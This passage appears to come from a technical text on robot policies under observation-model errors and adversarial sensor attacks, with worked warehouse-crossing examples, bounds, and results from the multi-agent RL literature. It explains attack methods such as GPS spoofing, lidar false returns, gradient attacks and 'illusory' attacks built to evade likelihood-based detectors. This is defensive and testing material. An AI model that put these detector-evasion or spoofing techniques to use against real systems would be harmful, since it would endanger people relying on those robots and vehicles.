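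Much of the reward in RockSample doesn't depend on the sensor, so even at δ = 1, where nature can choose almost any readings, the controller loses only 35%. A policy that ignores its sensors tolerates any error in them, so such a high tolerance doesn't show that the policy is well designed.

Two policies for inspecting machine parts make a fairer comparison because they perform equally well, each accepting about 1 in 100 faulty parts. One is for a measuring machine with 99% accuracy, the other for a machine with 90.2% accuracy. Kraske and colleagues found that the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more additional error.

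At the crossing, a robot with a better detector, whose miss rate is 0.01, could enter after a single "clear" reading and would also fail in 0.5% of attempts. Its miss rate could rise only to 0.02 before it broke the limit, a margin of 0.01 compared with 0.041 for the two-reading rule. The two-reading rule has the larger margin because it fails only when both readings are wrong.

However, this ranking depends on measuring errors by subtraction. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), which analyses robots that approximate their beliefs with samples, instead uses the ratio of the two models' observation probabilities. By that measure, the single-reading rule is more tolerant, because its miss rate can double, while the two-reading rule's can rise by only 41%. The right measure depends on the fault. Only the two-reading rule stays within the limit if a scratch on the lens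 adds 0.03 to the miss rate, but only the single-reading rule does if ageing makes every error 1.5 times as frequent.

### What a single δ leaves out

The loss can be much larger in some states than it is on average. In a larger version of the rover problem, with a grid to navigate, Kraske and colleagues accepted a 20% loss and found δ = 0.2. They then simulated 10,000 runs with the worst-case readings. When the corridor was passable, the rover took the detour more often but still arrived. The failures came when the corridor was impassable. This is the case in half the runs, so a 20% average loss means that the rover gets stuck in roughly 40% of the runs with an impassable corridor. An engineer who needs a limit for the impassable corridor has to analyse that case separately.

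The same δ also applies to every sensor. For the two robots carrying a load, δ is 0.041 if both detectors may get worse. If robot 2's detector stays at a miss rate of 0.1, robot 1's miss rate can rise to 0.2 before the team breaks the limit. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show which probabilities a policy is most sensitive to, and leave this to future work.

A more serious problem for a team is that the figure of 0.041 assumes the two detectors err independently. If the engineer applies δ to the joint observation model, the probability that both miss can rise only from 0.01 to 0.02, so the margin shrinks to 0.01. Low sun in the crossing uses up all of that margin, but separate tests of the two detectors would suggest that the full 0.041 remained.

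Finally, the method assumes that an observation with zero nominal probability never occurs. Suppose the detector sometimes sends a blank frame, which the designer thought impossible, and the surrounding software treats it as "clear". If blank frames replace 5% of the correct "occupied" readings, the robot fails in 1.1% of attempts. No value of δ covers this case, even 1. An engineer who anticipates the blank frame can fix this by giving it a small nominal probability, such as 0.001, and adding an arrow for it to the controller. The margin then falls only to 0.040.

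### Bounds from filter sensitivity

A robot that computes beliefs while it runs can go wrong in two ways. Its policy is designed for the wrong model, and the beliefs it feeds into that policy are wrong too. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, bound both effects with formulas, without analysing each controller separately. Their basic result needs no assumptions:

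d(η, η′) ≤ 2 (‖T − T′‖ + ‖Z − Z′‖)

Here η and η′ are the distributions of the robot's next belief under the two models, and d measures the distance between them. Each term on the right adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities in each row and takes the largest row total. If the detector's miss rate is off by δ, its rate of correct readings is also off by δ, so the row total is 2δ. With T correct, the bound is 4δ, or about 0.17 for a δ of 0.041.

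Errors can also build up from one update to the next. If eₜ is the average error in the belief after t steps, then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ K eₜ + ε

where ε is the error that the wrong model adds at each update, and K limits how much of the old error remains. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) describes the related question of filter stability, which is whether new measurements correct a belief that started out wrong. If K is below 1, a wrong starting belief fades away. A wrong observation model adds a new error at every step, and the bound on the average error settles at ε / (1 − K) instead of zero.

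One formula for K is (1 − t)(3 − 2z), where t and z measure how much the rows of T and Z overlap. The crossing stays occupied or clear throughout an attempt, so the rows of T don't overlap, which makes t = 0 and K = 2.6. The bounds on lost reward require γK < 1, which here means a discount factor γ below 0.39, so they don't apply to the crossing at any normal discount factor.

The bounds do apply if the crossing changes between occupied and clear with probability 0.4 at every step. Suppose both detector error rates are really 0.141 instead of the nominal 0.1, the discount is 0.95 and each step costs between 0 and 1. K is then about 0.49, and the robot's belief in "occupied" is off by at most 0.24 on average in the long run. If the robot computes its beliefs with the true model and only the policy is wrong, the bound on the total loss is about 9. If it uses the nominal model for both, as a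 real robot would have to, the bound is about 27, which is useless because the total cost can never exceed 20.

Real errors are probably much smaller than the bound. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) tested a similar bound by running two belief updates on the same simulated histories, one with the true model and one with an altered model. The belief error grew with the size of the alteration and was larger when the filter was less stable, but it stayed below the bound. The paper attributes the gap to worst-case constants.

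For a finished controller with a finite model, the interval Markov chain is the better tool because it uses how that controller responds to each reading. The formulas of Demirci and colleagues are more useful when the states or readings are continuous and no finite chain exists yet. They also bound the loss from dividing a continuous range into classes, which an engineer has to do before building a table like the one for TaxiNet.

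## Listing what sensor faults and attackers can exploit

The margin δ shows how much observation error a policy tolerates, but not where the error might come from. An engineer therefore needs a list of ways the observation model could fail, and can write most of it before any testing by reading the model. Five weaknesses belong on the list: aliasing, readings the robot trusts too much, errors wrongly treated as independent, readings to which the model assigns zero probability, and channels the model leaves out.

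### Reading the weaknesses off the model

To find aliases, the engineer compares the rows of Z two at a time, adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each reading. The sum, called the overlap, is 0 if a single reading always identifies the state and 1 if readings never help tell the two states apart. At the crossing it is 0.2. In the TaxiNet heading table it is 0.51 for "straight" and "right", 0.35 for "straight" and "left", and 0.15 for "left" and "right". If the plane is equally likely to point straight or right, even the best guess from one image is wrong about 25% of the time, which is half the overlap.

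Aliasing is dangerous only if the two states require different actions. Suppose staff sometimes leave a low trolley in the crossing, below the detector's beam. The detector then reports "clear" 90% of the time, just as it does when the crossing is clear. If a trolley is there in 1% of attempts, the robot drives into it in 0.81% of attempts under the two-reading rule and in 0.73% under the three-reading rule. More readings barely help here, but a second sensor mounted lower down could detect the trolley.

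A robot trusts a reading too much when its model overstates the ratio of the reading's probabilities in two states. For "clear" at the crossing, the model's ratio is nine. The engineer should check the readings with the largest ratios first, because they move the belief furthest. These ratios are often also the least certain, since the denominator is usually a very small probability that test data rarely estimate well. If the true miss rate is 0.3, a "clear" should divide the odds that the crossing is occupied by only three. After two "clear" readings, the robot would compute a belief of 0.012 that the crossing is occupied, when it should be 0.1.

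Some robots use a learned world model (a neural network that predicts what happens next) in place of T and Z, so there is no table to check. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tested four such models and found that altered inputs could make all four encode a false state. Pushing the predictions of one model, Cosmos 3, away from the truth was easy, but steering them to a chosen target was harder. That difficulty gives no protection at the crossing, where there are only two states and the attacker wants whichever one is false.

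Wherever the model multiplies the probabilities of readings, it can wrongly treat them as independent. The engineer should therefore check whether the readings share anything that can fail and is missing from the state, such as a power supply, a lens, a map or a perception network.

Zeros in Z are easy to find and can do the most damage. Suppose a designer assumes that the detector never misses, but gives false alarms with probability 0.1. After one "clear", the belief in "occupied" is 0. Every later update multiplies that 0 by another number, so even ten "occupied" readings in a row can't raise it. The software reports no error, and the robot enters. If the designer also rules out false alarms, an "occupied" after a "clear" has probability zero in both states, and the belief update divides by zero. If the program handles that error by skipping the reading, the belief stays at 0 and the robot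 still enters.

Raising the miss rate from zero to 0.001 fixes both problems. With the false-alarm rate still at 0.1, three "occupied" readings after a "clear" reading raise the belief in "occupied" to 0.53. A finite-state controller keeps no belief, so it needs an extra transition instead, as with the blank frame.

Missing channels are the hardest to spot because nothing in the model represents them. Z describes the detector, but the policy acts on whatever reaches the robot's computer. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, note that a false measurement may come from an attack on the sensor or on the communication link. Timing is another channel. If the readings arrive late, and there is a 0.05 probability that another robot enters a clear crossing during the delay, the belief that the crossing is occupied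 should be 0.06 after two "clear" readings instead of 0.012. Designers can find missing channels by listing every input to the computer, including maps, clocks and software updates, and looking for each one in the model.

### The crossing under four conditions

Here is the chance, per attempt, that the robot enters an occupied crossing when it requires two or three "clear" readings:

| Condition | Two readings | Three readings |
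|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| True miss rate is 0.3 | 4.5% | 1.35% |
| Errors are fully correlated | 5% | 5% |
| An attacker forges every reading as "clear" | 50% | 50% |

In the nominal model, a third reading cuts the robot's failure rate to a tenth. At a miss rate of 0.3, it still cuts the failure rate to about a third, and a fourth reading would bring it down to 0.4%, within the warehouse's 1% limit. The extra reading doesn't help when errors are correlated or readings are forged, because repetition only reduces independent errors.

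Real errors are usually part independent and part shared. Suppose something covers the lens in 2% of attempts, and the detector then always reports "clear". In the remaining attempts the errors are independent, at a rate that keeps the overall miss rate at 0.1. The robot enters an occupied crossing in 1.3% of attempts with two readings and 1.03% with three. More readings cannot reduce this below 1%, which is half the probability of a covered lens. To do better, the engineer has to make covered lenses rarer or detect them.

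Forging is the only condition in the table that needs an attacker, and 50% is the result for an attacker with no limits. What a weaker attacker could achieve depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker can change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge. In each row below, the attacker can forge at most one reading per attempt:

| Attacker | Two readings | Three readings |
|---|---|---|
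| Must choose in advance which reading to forge | 5% | 0.5% |
| Sees each true reading before deciding | 9.5% | 1.4% |

An attacker who sees the true readings avoids forging one that would have been "clear" anyway. The third reading helps against either attacker because at least two readings remain genuine.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rank threat models by the attacker's knowledge. At the top is access to the policy itself. Below that come recordings of observations with the actions that followed, then observations alone, then nothing at all. The less an attacker needs to know, the more plausible the threat, although such attacks are typically less effective. Andam and colleagues compare an attacker who can read and alter observations to someone intercepting a network connection, and one who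 can alter them without reading them to someone spoofing satellite positioning or lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. (Their experiments attack whole teams, which is a matter for the next section.)

### State-adversarial decision processes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a model for attacks on observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It is an MDP with one addition, a set B(s) for each state s. When the true state is s, the attacker chooses a false state ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the robot. The robot acts on ν(s), but the world moves on from the true state s. For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst attack satisfies

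V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

and repeated application of the right-hand side finds it, as in an ordinary MDP.

B(s) limits what the attacker can make a robot observe when the true state is s. For measurements such as positions and speeds, Zhang and colleagues include every state whose measurements each differ from the true ones by at most ε, the perturbation budget. At the crossing, if the attacker can hide a robot but not fake one, then B(occupied) = {occupied, clear} and B(clear) = {clear}.

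A POMDP with noise gives each false reading a fixed probability, regardless of the harm it would cause. Suppose a robot passes a shelf and will hit it if its position reading is off by more than 0.4 metres towards the shelf. If the error is random and evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, the robot hits the shelf one time in ten. An attacker who can shift the reading by up to 0.5 metres can cause the collision every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a POMDP's observation probabilities cannot capture the worst case. A robust POMDP can if it allows every probability distribution over the readings in B(s). *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) stresses that the robust MDP is a different model, because its opponent changes how the world behaves while the robot still sees the true state.

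Some familiar facts about MDPs no longer hold under attack. In a three-state example, the attacker makes the best MDP policy take the wrong action in every state, so it gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random gets some. Zhang and colleagues prove that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy is best from every starting state. These results cover only policies that react to the latest observation and attackers that always show the same false state for the same true state. They exclude an attacker who saves one forgery for the right moment, because that attacker must remember whether the forgery has been used.

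Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage an attack can do. The loss in value is at most

2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities within B(s))

where the change is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the first two factors come to 762. No policy could lose more than 40 in any case, so the bound says something only if an attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about 5%. A rule that switches from "stay back" to "enter" on a single reading shifts them by 100%. The bound is more useful as a training target than as a guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues use it that way, penalising a policy during training if a small change in the observation changes its actions.

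They tested this on simulated walking robots trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives average rewards per run. Within each row, the noise and the attacks have the same budget. The last column shows results for the better of two versions of the robust training.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack | Strongest attack after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
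| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 1,403 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,074 |

Random noise cut Hopper's reward by 8%, while the strongest of the five attacks tried cut it by 77%. Testing with random noise therefore reveals very little about what an attacker with the same budget could do. Robust training helped all three robots, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 defences were not robust enough against later attacks, which are trained to cause long-term damage.

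The budget also needs a precise definition. Zhang and colleagues set a budget for each step. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, set one for the whole run, which the attacker may divide unevenly between steps. If the square root of the summed squared shifts can be at most 1 metre, an attacker can shift the position reading by 0.1 metres at each of 100 steps or by 1 metre once. A robot that avoids the shelf under the small shifts may still hit it after the large one.

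### Attacks that a likelihood test misses

A robot can try to detect an attack by checking how well its readings fit the model. An attacker who forges every reading at the crossing as "clear" is easy to catch, because the robot then enters on every attempt. In the nominal model, it enters on 41% of attempts, so the probability of ten entries in a row is about 1 in 7,500.

If the attacker instead flips every reading, so that "occupied" becomes "clear" and vice versa, every sequence of readings is as likely as before, because the crossing is occupied half the time and the detector's two error rates are equal. The robot still enters in 41% of attempts, but nearly all of those entries (40.5% of attempts) are now into an occupied crossing. No test of the readings alone can reveal the attack before something goes wrong. The technician's test with a dummy robot would reveal it if the attack were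 active during the test, because the technician knows whether the crossing is occupied.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, develop this idea in general. The best possible detector compares how likely the robot's record of observations and actions is with and without an attack. It adds up the logarithms of these likelihood ratios and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log ratio in the absence of an attack, limits how well any such test can do. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed attacks, then

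α log(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL

An ε-illusory attack does the most damage possible while keeping the KL divergence at or below ε. If ε is zero, the attack is perfect, and the detector can do no better than guess.

Small values of ε still give the attacker time. To catch 90% of attacks with 3% false alarms, a detector needs a divergence of at least 2.1. If each crossing attempt contributes 0.01 and the attempts are independent, the detector needs at least 210 attempts.

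Staying hidden has a price for the attacker. In an example by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the rarer state now seems to occur twice as often as it should. To keep the frequencies right, the attacker can lie every time in the rarer state but only half the time in the other. The expected reward is then 1/6. (At the crossing, flipping every reading works only because the two states are equally likely.)

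Over longer runs, false observations also have to look physically consistent. The perfect attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues start from a false initial observation and then simulate what the robot would see next given its actions, so the whole false run is believable.

Learned ε-illusory attacks were tested on four simulated control tasks against a detector set to a 3% false-alarm rate. The detector caught nearly all of the earlier kinds of attack but very few of the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the earlier attacks easily, but they were about as likely to suspect an unattacked run as one under illusory attack. Ten people are too few to show that these two kinds of run are indistinguishable.

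In their experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the attacker considerable advantages by letting it know how the environment behaves and tuning ε to the detector's actual sensitivity. They also acknowledge that they worked only in simulation. But the flipped readings at the crossing don't depend on those experiments, and they show that the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the readings are genuine. The robot needs something the attacker does not control, such as a bump sensor or a second detector.

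### How many corrupted sensors a robot can tolerate

A second detector helps only if the robot can work out which of the two to believe. Control theory has an exact answer for linear systems, where

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, u the control input and y the list of sensor measurements. The vector e is the attack, whose entries are zero for uncorrupted sensors and can take any value for corrupted ones. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that with up to s corrupted sensors, the robot can always recover the true state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

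The threshold is 2s rather than s because the robot doesn't know which sensors are corrupted. Suppose two states x and x′ would produce different measurements on only 2s sensors. If x is true and s of those sensors are corrupted, the corrupted ones can give the readings expected under x′, while the other s give the readings expected under x. The robot would receive the same data if x′ were true and the other s sensors were corrupted, so neither more time nor better software can distinguish the two cases. If every pair of states differs on more than 2s sensors, only one state can explain the data with at most s corrupted sensors.

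If each sensor measures the full state, this requires 2s + 1 sensors, so tolerating one corrupted sensor takes three in total and tolerating two takes five. What the sensors measure also matters. Suppose a robot moving along a corridor must estimate its position and speed. Three position sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor, because any one of them also gives the speed over time. Two position sensors and ten speed sensors cannot, because without the two position sensors the robot's position cannot be determined.

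If half or more of the sensors are corrupt, recovering the state is impossible in the worst case. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) explains that this is because several states can produce the same measurements, which amounts to aliasing. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) nevertheless claims accurate recovery with half or more of the sensors corrupt, "as long as proper conditions are satisfied". The two are compatible only if those conditions exclude attacks in which the corrupt sensors agree on a consistent false state. A safety claim about a capable attacker cannot assume that such attacks won't occur.

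The theorem has several assumptions that robots often break:

- **Honest sensors have no noise.** With noise, a liar can hide in the honest sensors' error, so exact recovery is no longer possible, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) treats this case separately. Some protection remains. If two honest position sensors read 4.9 and 5.1 metres, the median of three readings stays between those values whatever the liar reports.
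- **The linear model is exact.** If a wheel slips and A does not allow for it, honest sensors can appear to contradict each other. Cameras with neural networks aren't linear sensors at all.
- **The corrupt sensors stay the same, and there are at most s of them.** Fawzi and colleagues defend the first part on the grounds that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. The second part is harder to justify when one cause can corrupt many sensors at once.
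- **The robot's own commands are genuine.** *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to corrupt actuators, which again count double.

For teams, *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020) analyses sensors that estimate the state without a central computer. Its guarantee requires the stronger condition that, after any 2s sensors are removed, the remaining sensors can determine the state from a single step's readings, not just from readings over time.

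A robot can sometimes act safely without recovering the state. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the system stays observable after losing any s sensors, but may not after losing 2s, the robot can still narrow its state down to a finite list. With even less redundancy, the list may be infinite. For example, if two position sensors read 3 and 5 metres and one of them may be wrong, the robot is at one of those two positions and can choose an action that is safe at both. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies the same idea to flight control. At the crossing, s + 1 noise-free detectors would be enough if the robot entered only when all of them reported "clear", because at least one would be correct, but a single corrupted detector could then keep the robot out permanently.

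Finding the list can take a lot of computation. The direct method tries every possible set of correct sensors, and if up to 5 of 20 sensors may be faulty or attacked, there are 15,504 sets to try. Tan and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so they compute safe commands from conservative bounds instead of the full list.

### Interference with real sensors

Researchers have shown that outsiders can alter the readings of several sensors that robots use. Most of these demonstrations used test vehicles or simulations, so they don't show how often such attacks happen.

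Shoukry and Tabuada cite an attack on the wheel-speed measurements of a car's anti-lock brakes that could make drivers lose control. Tan and colleagues mention a real-world experiment in which false encoder signals triggered a vehicle's anti-lock system, which eases the brakes to stop the wheels from locking.

In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin led by Todd Humphreys sent counterfeit satellite-positioning signals to a large yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The crew corrected a drift that did not exist and so steered the yacht off its real course, and no alarm sounded. The false positions were plausible enough to pass as ordinary drift, as in an illusory attack. A transmitter like this could also mislead every robot in a fleet at once. Five robots that compare their satellite positions would then have five corrupt sensors and no honest one. (False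 transponder signals raise a similar problem for aircraft.)

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), showed that false laser returns could make a car's perception software report an obstacle that wasn't there. In simulation, the car braked hard. An observation model that includes only missed objects and random false alarms doesn't cover this attack, because the attacker chooses when the false obstacle appears.

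Attackers can fool a camera by changing the scene. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a speed-limit sign. The stickers stay in view from frame to frame, so a robot that takes ten pictures may make the same mistake ten times. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) as evidence that large perturbations are practical. The attack in that paper uses a single specially shaped object that both kinds of sensor fail to detect. In the redundancy theorem, that object counts as two corrupt sensors, so a robot with one camera and one lidar has no uncorrupted reading left to compare them with.

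## Testing a robot team with false observations and messages

A tester runs a team's finished policies with altered readings or messages and counts the failures. This shows how the team behaves when its readings go wrong, while a list of weaknesses shows only where they may go wrong. Most published tests run in simulation, where collisions cause no damage and the tester can repeat an attack thousands of times.

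### A test plan

A tester can choose the false readings in three ways.

| Test | How the tester chooses the false readings | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | At random, within a budget | Trouble with worn or dirty sensors | Harmful errors that chance rarely produces |
| Step-by-step worst case | By finding the change that most disturbs the robot's next action | Policies that switch actions after a tiny change in their input | Errors that look minor now and cause a failure later |
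| Learned attacker | By training an attacker that earns a reward when the team does badly | Sequences of errors that lead to a failure many steps later | Failures that this particular attacker did not learn to cause |

Step-by-step tests usually use the gradient of the policy network, which shows how the network's output changes with each input number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises or lowers every input by the full budget ε, in whichever direction makes the robot's preferred action less likely. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, and whenever an input has changed by more than ε, it reduces the change to ε.

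Replacing one reading per attempt can do very different amounts of damage. The earlier attacker who forges a reading without seeing the true ones makes the two-reading rule fail in 5% of attempts, and the attacker who sees them first makes it fail in 9.5%. If a coin toss determines the replacement instead, the rule fails in 2.5%.

Each test should be run with one robot corrupted and again with all of them corrupted. Corrupting one robot shows whether the others can make up for its errors, while corrupting all of them simulates a shared cause of error, such as low sun or a bad software update. When two robots carry a load together, the team enters an occupied crossing in 5% of attempts if one robot's detector always reports "clear", and in 50% if both detectors do.

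### Why surviving a weak attack proves little

Nakanishi and colleagues ran eight attacks on each of several policies for simulated robots. They trained some of the attackers with PPO and others with SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Here are the average rewards for two of the policies, an undefended runner (HalfCheetah) and a two-legged walker trained with Zhang and colleagues' 2020 defence.

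| Attack | Undefended runner | Defended walker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,917 | 4,323 |
| Random noise | 5,674 | 4,320 |
| Strongest hand-designed attack | 3,447 | 4,097 |
| Strongest attacker trained with PPO | −61 | 3,967 |
| Strongest attacker trained with SAC | −128 | 281 |

Random noise again revealed little, reducing the runner's reward by only 4%. The walker is more worrying because an attacker trained with an algorithm other than PPO, under the same budget, removed more than 90% of its reward. The walker had kept over 90% against every hand-designed attack and both attackers trained with PPO, so a tester who ran only those attacks could reasonably have called it safe.

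A successful attack proves that a weakness exists under the stated threat model, but when an attack fails, there may still be a weakness that this attacker didn't find. A test report should therefore list each attacker with its budget and training time, and note if the testers tried only one learned attacker.

### What attacks on teams have found

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they called the first robustness analysis of a learned cooperative team. They used QMIX to train a team of five units in the strategy game StarCraft II, then attacked the team through one unit's observations. They first trained an attacker to find the actions by that unit that would hurt the team most. At each step of a game, they then looked for a way to alter the unit's observation so that the unit would choose such an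 action.

The attack cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%. It changed the unit's 96 input numbers, each between −1 and 1, by a total of 8.3 on average. A plain FGSM attack cut the win rate only to 28.7%, whereas a unit acting at random would have cut it to 3.4%. A worst-case test therefore has to find the wrong actions that matter to the team, rather than make a robot choose just any wrong action. Under the first attack, the unit typically hid until its teammates were almost beaten, then walked towards the enemy.

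Such failures may be hard to notice by watching one robot. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents with altered observations acted fairly normally but failed to cooperate.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, who needed the victim's network to compute their changes, Andam and colleagues needed only recorded observations. Robots that work together often see some of the same things, so some robots' observations help to predict another's. The attacker trains a network to make these predictions, then alters the observations to make the predictions as wrong as possible, which leaves the robots with conflicting views of the world. Recordings of only 1,000 time steps were enough for a strong attack.

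The experiments covered 22 simulated tasks, six of them with four robots fetching shelves in a warehouse. On five of those six, the attack did about as much damage as one that also used recorded actions to imitate the policy. When the attacker could alter only some of the robots, the attack stayed strong as long as it reached at least half the team.

Andam and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot read anything but adds a pattern of +ε and −ε to each robot's inputs. The patterns push the robots in unrelated directions. On the warehouse tasks and a set of food-gathering tasks, this attack consistently did more damage than the most harmful of several kinds of random noise, but on several StarCraft tasks it was hardly more damaging. The attack requires no training, so testers could run it alongside ordinary noise with almost no extra work.

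These results are about lost reward rather than safety, and the experiments included no defences. Conflicting views can even prevent a collision. If the two robots with the load disagree, for example, it stays where it is. Two robots approaching a crossing from different sides could crash for the same reason. A safety test has to count collisions separately from delays. (Delays matter too. In the worst case, Andam and colleagues' attack made a food-gathering task take almost four times as long.)

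In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) disturbed agents' observations with random noise, gradient attacks and learned attackers, targeting either one agent or all of them. They disturbed the agents' actions in similar ways. Another test varied physical quantities such as mass, bringing the total to 13 conditions. The 18 tasks involved controlling robot hands, quadcopters, traffic lights and power grid voltage.

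For each condition, the researchers measured robustness as the team's reward during the disturbance. They measured resilience by restarting the team from the disturbed state, with no further interference, and seeing how well it recovered. Across all conditions, training settings and random seeds, they ran 82,620 experiments. Li and colleagues call the environments "real-world" because they are based on real robots or data, but the experiments ran in simulators.

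Teams that did well without disturbance also tended to do well under mild disturbance, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A team's robustness to wrong actions was a poor predictor of its robustness to wrong observations, so teams need to be tested for both. Of the three learning algorithms tested, MADDPG did best with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations.

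Li and colleagues also conclude that robustness does not carry over between attacks on one agent and attacks on all. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker. They gave attacks on a single agent a budget of 0.2 and attacks on all agents a budget of 0.1, so the size of the error changed along with the number of victims. Their statistical test shows that results are less closely related across the two settings than within each one, not that they are unrelated. Testing both kinds of attack is still sensible, since nothing in the data suggests that one test can replace the other.

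Better training settings alone raised robustness by 35% on average, but the researchers chose those settings partly for their robustness scores, so the gain may be smaller on a new task. Having all agents share one network reduced robustness overall, but a further analysis found that sharing helped when the agents were of the same type, as they would be in many warehouse fleets.

### Training a team to withstand attacks

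Adversarial training includes altered observations in the training runs, so that the policy learns to act well despite them. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tried this on four simulated robots that had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid within 64 steps. The robots share one policy, and each sees only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. The recipe has four steps:

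1. Train an ordinary policy and keep a frozen copy of it.
2. Continue training, but alter about 30% of the observations with FGSM or PGD, using the frozen copy to compute the changes.
3. Add Zhang and colleagues' penalty for reacting to the worst small change in an observation, and a similar penalty for random changes.
4. Test the policy under attack every few rounds, and keep the version that does best there rather than the one with the highest ordinary reward.

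The frozen copy matters because the policy soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly fixed actions when the attacks kept adapting to its current version. A longer training procedure then fine-tunes the resulting policy to keep the same action under random noise, an idea borrowed from a method for proving safety bounds.

Ahmed measured the percentage of robots that reached their goals in time under 21 attacks of different kinds and strengths. The last two columns come from a separate check that ran PGD from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate.

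| Training | No attack | Average over the 21 attacks | Worst of the 21 | PGD check, ε = 0.20 | PGD check, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Four-step recipe | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| With fine-tuning | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

Both recipes help in every attacked column and lower performance by at most about one percentage point without an attack. The size of the benefit is less clear. Ahmed attributes the ordinary policy's 2.5% to a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.20, yet it scored 72.5% under the more thorough PGD search with the same budget. Perhaps this is because both attacks try to change the robots' actions, and the changes PGD finds happen to cause fewer jams. The full recipe gains 75 percentage points under FGSM and 10 under PGD, so quoting only the larger figure would be misleading.

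The gradient attacks are also artificial. Each cell in a robot's view is coded as 0 or 1, so rounding the inputs to the nearest whole number would undo any change of 0.20 or 0.30. Ahmed adds no such processing, to test the training alone. A sensor that falsely detects a robot changes a cell from 0 to 1, so the noise tests that flip whole cells resemble this error more closely than the gradient attacks do. Ahmed reports no collision rates and acknowledges that the study did not test larger maps or teams.

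Training against a learned attacker takes more computation. One established method alternates between training the robot and training the attacker. In Nakanishi and colleagues' comparison, this raised the number of simulation steps for the runner from 5 million to 10 million. Their own method avoids the extra steps by using the robot's estimates of future reward to find the most harmful observations.

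Such a defence can still greatly reduce a robot's reward when there is no attack. With the standard SAC algorithm, the runner's reward was 10,985 without an attack and −51 under the worst one. With one version of their new method, Nakanishi and colleagues got 6,027 and 4,647. The loss was much smaller for the walker, where another version reduced the reward without an attack from 5,866 to 5,604 and raised the reward under the worst attack from 337 to 4,981. These were single robots, so the results don't show how much reward a team would lose.

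### False messages at the crossing

A robot has to decide how far to trust its teammates' messages. Suppose its own detector reads "occupied" at the crossing, which raises its belief that the crossing is occupied from 0.5 to 0.9. Two teammates then report "clear". The robot's new belief depends on the assumptions about those reports in its observation model.

| Assumption about the teammates | Both report "clear" if occupied | Both report "clear" if clear | Belief in "occupied" |
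|---|---|---|---|
| They are ordinary detectors | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Each has a 0.2 chance of being compromised, independently | 0.28² = 0.078 | 0.92² = 0.846 | 0.45 |
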